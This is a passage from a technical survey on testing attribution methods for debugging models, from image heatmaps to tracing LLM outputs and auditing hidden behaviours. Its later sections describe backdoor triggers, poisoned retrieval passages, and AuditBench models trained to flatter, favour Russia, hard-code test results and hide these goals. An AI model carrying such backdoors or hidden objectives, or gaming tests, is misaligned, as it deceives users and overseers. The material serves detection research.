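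Mislabelled training examples were harder to detect. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, then compared heatmaps for the same photograph from two networks, one trained with its correct label and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a person looking at the heatmaps would have little chance of picking out the mislabelled photographs. This is not very surprising, because the label isn't part of the photograph and a heatmap can only divide credit among pixels. It might show that the network relies on the animal's ears, but that is compatible with either label. Methods that rank training examples by their influence on a prediction seem better suited to finding mislabelled examples, and Adebayo and colleagues report promising early results for them.

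To test the bug in the weights, they repeated the randomization check that guided backpropagation had already failed. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and randomized its layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output. Faulty code could randomize weights in this way by accident. Guided backpropagation failed again, and so did several related methods. Their heatmaps hardly changed when the layers near the output were randomized.

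These methods pass relevance down from the output to the pixels, combining it in a way that favours positive contributions. After many such steps, the result barely depends on the starting point. In a simplified example, each layer turns a pair of relevance scores $(a, b)$ into $(2a + b,\; a + 2b)$. After three layers, (1, 0) has become (14, 13) and (0, 1) has become (13, 14). The first score's share of the total, which started at 100% in one case and 0% in the other, is now 52% and 48%. After a few more layers the difference is negligible, so damage near the output barely changes the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Sixt and colleagues that methods of this family converge in this way.

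The test is a good reason to avoid those methods, but it is a poor example of a debugging problem. A network with a random top layer gives random answers, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect immediately.

Finally, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. The heatmaps often looked much like those from a network trained on clothing. With integrated gradients, the heatmaps from the clothing network and the digit network had a similarity of 0.69, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was −0.003, which means the order of the pixels in one was unrelated to their order in the other. The heatmaps probably looked alike because both followed the outline of the same shirt or shoe.

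If heatmaps with unrelated rankings can have a similarity of about 0.7, then the high similarities for mislabelled photographs mainly show that the heatmaps would look alike to a person. They don't rule out a difference that a program could detect.

### Forcing a model to use a known feature

The background test assumes that the network ignored the animals. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by training a model on the same data. The model was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, but also on the animals alone. A heatmap that assigns some importance to the dog may therefore be correct, even though the strict mask would penalize it.

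They fix this by making the original content useless. They take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a new label by tossing a coin. The bird now carries no information about the label, so no model's expected accuracy can exceed 50%. They then add a signal, such as a watermark, to every photograph with a positive label, so any model that does well must be using the signal.

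They trained 100 models in this way, with five kinds of signal: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Seventy of the models were more than 95% accurate on their 200 test photographs. A model that ignored the signal would get 190 or more right with a probability of about $10^{-44}$.

For a region $F$ of the image, and pixel scores $s_1, \ldots, s_D$, they measured the region's share of the attribution:

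$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}.$$

If $F$ is the area the signal occupies, the share should be close to 100%. In photographs without a watermark, $F$ is the area where the watermark would have been, because the model may rely on its absence.

SHAP did best of the five methods. On average, it gave 69% of the attribution to regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random heatmap would have given them 40%. A pixel inside the region therefore received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it. An engineer might well notice the region from this difference, but the model used practically nothing else, so an accurate method would have given the region close to 100%. No method did so consistently, and SHAP's results differed greatly between kinds of signal.

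The methods often did better when the watermark was present than when it was missing. If a model predicts "negative" because the corner of a photograph is empty, but the heatmap highlights the bird's wing, a person could easily conclude that the wing mattered. SHAP gave more attribution to more conspicuous watermarks, which a person looking through the photographs would probably find without a heatmap. The other methods showed no consistent trend as watermarks became more conspicuous.

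Random labels are an extreme case, since real medical images contain a disease as well as a tag. Zhou and colleagues also kept each original label with a probability $r$ between 0.5 and 1, so that the bird carried some information about the label. With $r = 0.8$, a model can get at most 80% accuracy from the bird alone and about 100% from the watermark alone, while a model with neither gets 50%. The watermark therefore adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes after the bird. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, at least 35 points, which leaves at most 15 for the bird. The watermark should therefore get at least 70% of the credit. In general, its minimum share is $1.5 - r$ for a nearly perfect model. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, but its attributions to the other four signals showed no such trend.

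They found an even weaker result in text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. A network learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. People often read a network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of the sentence, as importance scores. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

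Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real model. The developer plants a known signal in similar data, trains a model that has to use the signal, and checks whether the method highlights it. This requires one extra round of training. If the method misses the signal, the developer knows not to rely on it for signals of that kind.

### Signals that nobody suspects

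In all these tests, the researchers knew which defect to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where an engineer receives a defective model and does not know what is wrong with it.

Researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognize dog breeds. In the training data, one class always came with an irrelevant signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

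Their measures all use SSIM, but they compare different heatmaps.

- For a known signal, they take a spurious network's heatmap for an image with the signal and compare it with a mask that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- For an unknown signal, they take an image without the signal and compare the heatmaps of a spurious network and a normal one. A high score is bad, because the defective network then looks healthy.
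- For false alarms, they take a normal network's heatmap for an image with the signal and compare it with a spurious network's heatmap or with the mask. A high score is bad, because the healthy network then looks defective.

With the hospital tag, the scores for a known signal were fairly high, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can detect visible signals the user already knows about. The false-alarm scores make this conclusion less convincing. The table gives the similarity to the mask for networks that rely on the tag and those that don't.

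| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, doesn't | Knees, relies on tag | Knees, doesn't | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

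An engineer needs the two numbers in each pair to differ widely. On the dog photographs they are nearly equal, and for the plain gradient, the healthy network's heatmap matches the mask better than the defective network's does. A highlighted tag in one of those heatmaps is therefore very little help in judging whether the network relied on the tag.

Results were worse for the blurred background, where similarity to the mask was only 0.13 to 0.35 even though the researchers knew about the blur. These figures are hard to reconcile with another table in the paper's appendix, which lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on the hand X-rays. Still, the low figures agree with the trouble that Zhou and colleagues had with signals other than watermarks.

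For unknown signals, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods don't work, but their measure supports this only for guided backpropagation. On images without the tag, its heatmaps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. For the other three methods the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42, so the two networks' heatmaps looked quite different, which is the better outcome by the paper's own definition. But heatmaps might differ just as much between two normal networks trained from different random starting weights, and one would need to measure that to interpret the result. An engineer who has only one network also can't compare its heatmaps with those of a normal network.

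The same conclusion follows more simply from the fact that a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. At most, it could highlight the empty corner where a tag would normally be, and the engineer would have to guess why.

An engineer who already suspects the tag has little need for an attribution, because they can paste the tag onto other images and see whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to decide which networks relied on a spurious signal. It measures the tag's effect directly, without requiring anyone to interpret a heatmap. Attributions would therefore be most valuable for signals that nobody suspects.

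An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may still come across images that contain it. If 1% of the images have the tag and the engineer inspects heatmaps for 50 random images, there is a 39% chance that at least one will show it. If only one image in 1,000 has the tag, the chance is 5%. In the hand X-rays, every image from one of the five age groups had the tag, so the engineer would see it almost immediately. But the engineer might not recognize the problem even then. In the same paper's user study, participants who had no warning did not conclusively reject the spurious models.

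### Backdoors as known causes

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, and then gives a fixed wrong answer. Such a model is useful for testing attributions because the researchers know that the trigger causes the error and where the trigger is in the image.

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tests whether attributions can guide the repair of an image containing a backdoor trigger. The test restores the pixels with the highest attributions to their values in the original image, which has no trigger. If those pixels cover the trigger, the model should return to its normal answer. The repaired image consists entirely of pixels from two real inputs, so the test mostly avoids the grey holes that deletion tests leave in images. The benchmark, BackX, also reports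 trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that were replaced.

Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. Methods that use gradients at the pixels, including integrated gradients, generally beat those that enlarge a coarse map from one of the network's later layers. The benchmark leaves out LIME and SHAP because they take a lot of computation and their reliability is in doubt, so its results can't confirm SHAP's lead in the watermark experiments.

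Every method was better at lowering the model's score for the wrong class than at restoring its score for the right one, possibly because breaking a trigger can be easier than finding all of it. If a model recognizes a watermark by two of its letters, restoring the original pixels under those two letters returns the model to its normal answer, even though most of the watermark is still there. On ImageNet, replacing random pixels was enough to undo one type of invisible trigger, so that combination could not test the methods, and Yang and colleagues excluded it.

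The results also depended on settings that users rarely think about. Gradient-based methods did better when the researchers ignored the sign of the importance scores. Methods that use coarse maps did better when they explained the model's probabilities, while integrated gradients and its variants did better when they explained the logits, the raw values from which the model computes those probabilities. Yang and colleagues chose settings for each family largely from these results, then compared the methods on the same benchmark. This is fair to the methods, but someone looking for an unknown defect has no known trigger to choose settings with.

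More visible triggers were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn an obvious trigger without adjusting its weights much, so the trigger doesn't receive more attribution.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared attribution methods with a simple edge detector, a baseline that the other experiments lack. An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply and uses no information about the model. They ran it and 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on images that contained a small patch as the trigger, and measured the correlation between each heatmap and the area of the patch. Most of the attribution methods struggled to beat the edge detector.

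An edge detector is a fairly strong baseline here because a smiley face or a green star pasted onto a photograph has many edges. The correlation is also a strict measure. The patch covered about 8% of the image. A heatmap that marked only a quarter of the patch, and nothing else, would lead a person straight to the trigger, but the correlation would be just 0.48. Still, if a method can't outperform a program that never uses the model, its heatmaps are not good evidence about the model.

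Casper and colleagues get better results from feature synthesis, which generates images that make the model give a particular answer and doesn't need an example of the trigger. People who saw the generated images had to choose the real trigger from eight options. Even with the best methods, they chose correctly less than half the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more than attribution with less information, but they scored attribution by a pixel correlation and didn't give anyone the multiple-choice test with heatmaps.

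### From planted defects to natural ones

Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that interpretability tools have found comparatively few bugs that nobody knew about. An attribution explains an input the user already has, so it can't reveal a failure whose trigger is missing from the data. If the data do contain the trigger, the user may do just as well by looking at which images the model gets wrong. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues in which attributions helped less than example images. The only earlier successes they mention are in guiding searches for small changes to a text that make a language model fail.

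The hospital model in the previous section is a partial answer, since attributions of the loss exposed a broken anaesthesia field that no researcher had planted. But its data was a table with named columns, so an engineer could tell from a spike in one column which records to check. For images, Adebayo and colleagues list several cases in which explanations revealed a natural shortcut, including work by DeGrave and colleagues on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They add that the researchers often already knew about or suspected the signals involved. Like the anaesthesia example, these cases show that attributions can help find natural defects, but they don't show how often attributions succeed.

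Planting defects lets researchers measure how often a method finds the cause of a failure. However, a typical planted trigger is small, has a strong effect and is the only thing wrong with the model, while natural defects are often larger, weaker and accompanied by others.

Many natural signals have no clear position in an image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that was meant to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. If a scanner makes the whole image slightly grainier, a heatmap that correctly shows what the network relies on may cover the entire X-ray and look much like one from a network that examines the whole hip.

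Natural signals can also be weak. In the experiments of Casper and colleagues, the patches changed the model's answer in 92% to 98% of cases. The most natural triggers, ordinary objects already in the photographs such as a fork or an apple, worked in only 31% to 43%. The attribution test used only the patches. In the language-model experiment by Lee and colleagues (2025), even the best method did badly on the less aggressively trained version of the model, which suggests that the strength of the signal makes a large difference.

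Several natural signals may each lead a model to the same prediction. Suppose a hospital's X-rays have both a tag and a characteristic grain, and a network outputs 1 if either is present. With a baseline that has neither, the tag and the grain each get a Shapley value of 1/2. An engineer who sees the tag in the heatmap, crops it out and retrains may get a network that relies entirely on the grain. The attribution was correct and the engineer removed a real defect, but the model still fails at another hospital.

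A method that finds planted triggers may therefore still miss natural defects. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool, even though they agree that finding planted triggers may be much easier than real debugging. A model may use only part of a trigger, and a faithful heatmap then gets a low score for leaving out the rest. Testing the repair, as BackX does, avoids this penalty, provided that random pixels don't repair the image equally well.

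## Tracing a language model's bad output to its source

Deleting a feature and rerunning the model is easier with text than with photographs, where the deletion leaves a grey patch. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google search tool that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce when someone asked about cheese not sticking. The tool gives a language model web text along with the question, and here that text included a joke comment.

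Saying that the joke was responsible could mean that it made the model more likely to mention glue, or that deleting it would have prevented the bad advice. The first can be true without the second, because another page might repeat the joke. Neither claim explains why the model presented the joke as cooking advice, which depends on how its developers trained it.

Attribution methods for language models mostly measure how much a feature influences the output and how the output changes when the feature is removed. The features are either passages of the context (the text the model receives along with the question) or directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer).

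### Passages as features

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that cause a model's statement from passages that support it. Suppose an article says that a drug lowers the risk of stroke by 3%, and the model misreads that sentence and writes 30%. A search for supporting evidence finds nothing, but someone debugging the answer needs to see the sentence the model misread.

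Their method is a version of LIME with sentences as the features. It makes random versions of the context by keeping each sentence with probability one half, then fits the linear formula to the log odds that the model writes the same response. The fitting procedure sets most coefficients to zero. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much.

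Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested influence by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the log probability of the model's statement fell. ContextCite, using 32 random versions of the context, matched or beat the alternatives on three datasets and two models. This test measures faithfulness, since nobody had planted a cause. They also tested localization with inserted text that was known to have changed the response, and ContextCite ranked that text first more than 95% of the time.

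ContextCite can also indicate, in principle, that none of the sentences in the context caused the output. If the model answers from what it learned in training, deleting sentences makes little difference, and every score should be close to zero.

### Searching a long context

Attribution becomes harder when several passages are involved. With two passages, either one may be enough to produce a wrong answer, as when two pages repeat the same error, or the model may need both. For example, it can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only if one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. If the probability of the answer is either 0 or 1, three ways of scoring the passages give these results.

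| Scoring method | Either passage is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with this passage alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Fall in probability when only this passage is deleted (leave-one-out) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Only the Shapley value detects the passages in both cases, but estimating it for hundreds of passages requires running the model a great many times. TracLLM reduces the number of runs by scoring groups of passages. It finds five suspect passages among 200 as follows.

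1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than five groups. This gives eight groups of 25 passages.
2. Treat each group as a single feature and estimate its Shapley value for the probability of the wrong answer, using a sample of random orders.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split the remaining groups in half and score the new groups in the same way. Continue until five single passages remain.

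The search takes six rounds and scores at most 58 groups, with no more than ten in any round.

TracLLM averages only the highest 20% of each passage's marginal contributions, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning contributes only when the other half of the chain is already there. It also runs the search with each of the three scoring methods in the table and takes each passage's highest score, so the results are no longer Shapley values.

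Wang and colleagues prove that the search with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage in both of the table's cases if it looks for at least as many suspects as there are responsible passages. The proof assumes that those passages alone determine whether the answer appears, an assumption that real models don't fully meet.

### Using attention weights

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later method from several of the same researchers, uses the model's attention weights. As a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), these weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. A simple way to score a passage is to average the weights on its tokens.

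That average dilutes the signal, because only a few tokens in a passage carry meaningful weight, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest. Repeated passages also split the attention between them, because the weights at each step add up to 1. If ten tokens are equally relevant, none can receive more than a tenth. To reduce the number of copies sharing attention, AttnTrace computes scores for a random 40% of the passages at a time and averages them over 30 such draws.

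There was reason to doubt that this would work. In the beer-review experiment described earlier, the only words that predicted the label received hardly more attention than their share of the text. ContextCite also found that attention came close to its own method on one model and did badly on the other.

### Known passages as a test

Both papers tested their methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, using inserted text as the known cause. In the MuSiQue test, the researchers inserted the text five times at random places in documents of about 11,000 words, which they divided into 100-word passages. In the HotpotQA test, they added five false texts per question to a database and gave the model the 50 most relevant entries. Each method selected five passages. For precision and recall, a passage counts as correct if it contains any inserted text.

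| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | MuSiQue seconds | HotpotQA precision and recall | HotpotQA seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Shapley values, few random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
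| LIME/ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Attention with learned weights | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace's recall of 0.81 on MuSiQue is close to the highest possible with five guesses, because there were about six passages to find on average. Inserted text that crosses a passage boundary counts as two passages.

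Many of the other results follow from having five copies. Leave-one-out does badly because removing one copy leaves the other four. ContextCite has a similar problem because a random half of the context lacks all five copies only once in 32 times, so the wrong answer would become much less likely in only about 16 of the 500 random versions it used here. The Shapley values were limited by using only five random orders. With 20, they reached a precision of 0.95 on MuSiQue but took about half an hour per answer.

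Scoring each passage alone performs as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue and takes about a hundredth of the time. However, with only one inserted copy, its recall averaged 0.84 over three datasets, compared with 0.93 for TracLLM. When the bad output depended on two inserted passages together, its recall was 0.14, compared with 0.95 for TracLLM. AttnTrace also had a recall of at least 0.98 on such pairs in a separate comparison.

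The TracLLM paper includes a baseline that never runs the model under investigation. It uses a separate text-comparison model to rank passages by how similar their meaning is to the wrong answer. On MuSiQue, it had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61, about the same as ContextCite. The inserted text contains the wrong answer, so even a text search for that answer might do well. An attribution method should have a larger advantage when the model has misread a passage or combined several, because the wrong answer then appears nowhere in the context.

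### Deleting the passage

Finding the inserted text shows that a method can locate a known cause. Both papers also tested removal by deleting the five highest-ranked passages and running the model again. With three inserted copies in the MuSiQue documents, the model gave the planted wrong answer in 77% of cases before TracLLM's deletions and 3% afterwards. Deleting five random passages would remove all three copies only about once in 23,000 tries, so this test avoids the problem BackX had with triggers that random repairs could undo.

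On HotpotQA the rate fell from 68% to 19%. The model gave the same wrong answer 17% of the time even when nobody had inserted anything, so most of the remaining errors probably had another source. The test also counts only whether the planted answer disappears, so a model that replaces it with a different wrong answer would pass.

In AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues traced GPT-5's wrong answers using the attention weights of the much smaller Llama model, because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's. They still found 92% of the inserted passages, and deleting the five highest-scoring passages lowered the rate of planted answers from 60% to zero. Scores from a different model can't faithfully describe GPT-5's computation, but these scores found the causes of its wrong answers because the two models respond to the same text.

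That also suggests that if GPT-5 made a mistake Llama wouldn't, such as misreading a sentence, Llama's attention might point to the wrong part of the text.

Another test of AttnTrace included clean contexts. The detector DataSentinel had flagged every long context as suspicious, including the clean ones. When given only AttnTrace's top three passages, it flagged 6% of the clean contexts and missed between 0% and 21% of the contexts with inserted text, depending on the type. So AttnTrace can be useful even when its top-ranked passage is harmless, as long as something else checks that passage.

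Neither method explains a wrong answer that comes from the model's training. Wang and colleagues suggest checking how probable the answer is without context. If the probability is high, deleting passages is unlikely to help.

### Directions inside the model

When the cause of a bad output isn't in the context, researchers can look for it in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a latent, and OpenAI says people can often interpret latents.

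Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use latents to study bad responses from OpenAI models. They take a prompt to which a model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and collect one response of each kind. For each response they score latent $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt by

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\bigr).$$

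Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at that token, $\bar a$ is the average list over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the latent's direction. The gradient $g_t$ is the rate at which the loss on the response changes with the activations, and the loss is higher when the response is less probable. The score estimates how much resetting the latent to its average would raise the loss. This is feature ablation with an average baseline, except that it uses a gradient instead of rerunning the model for each latent, which would take far too long because the autoencoders typically have about two million latents.

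Suppose a latent is 3 units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad response by 0.2. Its score for that response is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If each extra unit raises the loss on the good response by 0.05, its score for that response is −0.15. Dupre la Tour and Mossing rank latents by the difference between the two scores, here 0.75, after averaging over tokens and pairs of responses. A latent at its average level scores zero even if it could strongly affect the response, and so does a very active latent that has no effect.

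The ranking estimates which latents make bad responses more likely relative to good ones. It can't explain why the model responded badly on one occasion and well on another, because both responses come from the same prompt and each latent is equally active in both calculations.

The scores are approximate because the gradient may change between the latent's actual value and its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that integrated gradients could improve the approximation when this happens.

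### Steering as a check

To check the ranking, the researchers used steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. They subtracted each of the top 100 latents in the misbehaving model to see whether its responses improved, and added each one in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether its responses got worse. GPT-5 graded the new responses.

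The first model they studied had been trained further on inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They compared 35 pairs of responses for this model. The second model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, and for this one they compared 148 pairs. In both cases, steering with many of the top latents changed the behaviour in the expected direction. The top latents did so more often, and by more on average, than the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misbehaving and well-behaved models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also plotted the typical effect of steering with random latents, a sensible baseline because almost any disturbance could change a model's responses somewhat.

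The same latent ranked first in both cases. It is associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Adding it increased misaligned responses by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second, more than any other latent they tested.

Subtracting a latent comes close to a removal test. If the bad responses become rarer, at least some of them depended on that direction. Adding the latent to a healthy model gives weaker evidence about the original failure, because a direction that represents extreme rhetoric might make almost any model sound extreme, whether or not it caused the original bad responses.

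Neither experiment is a localization test like those used for passages, because nobody knows which latent is the correct answer. The training fault is known in the first experiment, where the model misbehaved after learning from false health information. But the top latents that Dupre la Tour and Mossing list as examples relate to things like murder, fraud and hypocrisy. An engineer would learn something about the character of the bad responses from this list, but would have little reason to check the health data.

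A failure can also come from something that training has weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines latents that became less active after training on bad advice. Several relate to the persona of a helpful assistant, and OpenAI reports that they are causally linked to good behaviour. The attribution formula can identify such latents because a latent whose activation is below its average gets a positive score if raising it would make the bad response less likely.

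### Looking for an unknown behaviour

Latent attribution starts from bad responses that someone has already collected, but an auditor may not know what the bad behaviour is. Marks and colleagues studied this situation by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking teams of people to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. It also introduces a larger test in which an AI agent investigates.

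Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. This resembles top-10 accuracy, but without a fixed list of candidates there is no simple chance level. The investigator had 16 runs per model with each tool.

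The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model under investigation. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write many text openings, which the model under investigation then continues outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Autoencoders did help with one of the models that argued against AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which had shown active latents for AI governance and regulation. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from the 56 models on which they tried the tool. Several other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

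The autoencoder tool in AuditBench lists the latents that are most active on 50 general prompts. It doesn't calculate their influence on any output, so its poor results don't show that latent attribution would fail. But an investigator couldn't easily use attribution at the start, because it requires examples of the behaviour. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* criticises sparse autoencoders more broadly, citing their failure to beat even simple baselines on another benchmark, AxBench.

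Useful evidence from a tool didn't always lead the investigator to the right answer. One set of models cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering could also be misleading. When the investigator could steer models towards honesty, they often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. A change under steering is therefore poor evidence when the only sign of the behaviour is the model's own description of itself.

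AuditBench measures whether an investigator can name a behaviour, but doesn't require the investigator to find the latent behind it or the training data that produced it. One tool still revealed something about the training data. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the tool made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, much like the users in their training data. Following this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

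Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Minder and colleagues, in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. It inferred the subject of that training better than agents that could only prompt the model. The training was narrow, however, which may leave unusually clear traces. Confirming that particular examples caused a behaviour would require removing them, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour still appears.

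## Benchmarks built from recorded attacks and faults

Industrial plants log their sensor readings and commands, so researchers can use the logs of a past attack or breakdown to check whether an attribution method finds where it began. For most incidents, nobody knows the cause for certain. SWaT and WADI are exceptions because the operators carried out the attacks themselves. SWaT was recorded at a water treatment plant and WADI at a water distribution system, both in Singapore.

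The attacks are deliberately introduced faults, like the corrupted columns at Meta. But the rest of the plant reacts to an attack, so the manipulated component may be only one of many with abnormal readings.

### Raw errors at the first alarm

Fung and colleagues tested attribution methods on 156 manipulations, each affecting one sensor or actuator. Of these, 43 came from SWaT and 24 from WADI. They generated the other 89 in a simulator of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. In each simulated manipulation, they set one sensor or actuator to 2, 3 or 5 standard deviations above its mean, or 2 below, and let the simulated plant respond.

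The researchers trained five anomaly detectors on normal data. Two of them, an autoregressive model (AR) and a method called PASAD, examine each feature separately. The other three are neural networks (a convolutional network, a GRU and an LSTM) that predict the next value of every feature from the last 50 time steps of all features. The researchers counted a manipulation as detected if the error passed the alarm threshold during the manipulation. They then ranked the features by their raw error at the moment the threshold was first passed.

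| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated component first | In top 5 | In top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Ranking SWaT's 51 features at random would put the right component first about 2% of the time, so raw errors are clearly informative. But the best result is only 39%, and it excludes the 53 manipulations that the convolutional network missed. Counting those as failures lowers the figure to 26% (40 of 156).

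Fung and colleagues suggest that AR and PASAD perform worst because they do not model relationships between features. When a pump responds normally to a false reading, these detectors register only that the pump has changed.

The alarm thresholds may also have contributed. For AR and PASAD, the researchers set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on normal data, so one normal time step in 200 exceeds it. A manipulation lasting 600 time steps would contain about three accidental alarms even if it had no effect, and a ranking made at one of them would not reflect the manipulation. The networks' threshold was the 99.95th percentile, which would give only 0.3 accidental alarms over the same period.

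Kravchik and Shabtai had earlier reported better results for raw errors. The one to four highest-ranked features, depending on the attack, correctly located eight of ten SWaT attacks. They did not evaluate the dataset's other attacks; Fung and colleagues count 32 in total. Ten attacks are too few to support a claim of 80% accuracy. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 49% to 94%. That range includes the table's 57% for the convolutional network's top five, so the two results may not conflict.

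### Attribution methods and timing

Fung and colleagues adapted eight attribution methods to the neural networks, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and a form of feature ablation. They chose the best three with an artificial test. They took a normal input and treated the network's prediction as correct, so that the error was zero, then shifted one feature by two standard deviations to make it the only source of error.

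For the convolutional network on SWaT, the shifted feature had an average position of 2.6 with both SHAP and a saliency map, which multiplies each input value by the gradient of the prediction error. Its average position was 3.8 with LEMNA, a method related to LIME and designed for security models, and 16.4 with raw errors.

The order reversed on the recorded and simulated manipulations. At the first alarm, raw errors had a better AvgRank than all three attribution methods with every network. The artificial test was easier because nothing else in the plant could react to the shift, so there were no symptoms, and because the researchers controlled exactly how much of the disturbance the network received.

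How much of the attack the network's input contains depends on when the alarm sounds. If it sounds 3 time steps into an attack, 47 of the 50 steps in the input are still normal. If it sounds after 300 steps, the whole input comes from the attack, but other components have had time to respond. In one SWaT attack, an attacker raised a chemical sensor's reading to 16. The sensor's prediction error was too small to set off the alarm, but the false reading shut down the plant's reverse-osmosis process. The GRU raised the alarm more than 100 seconds after the attack began, when many other features had drifted from their predicted values.

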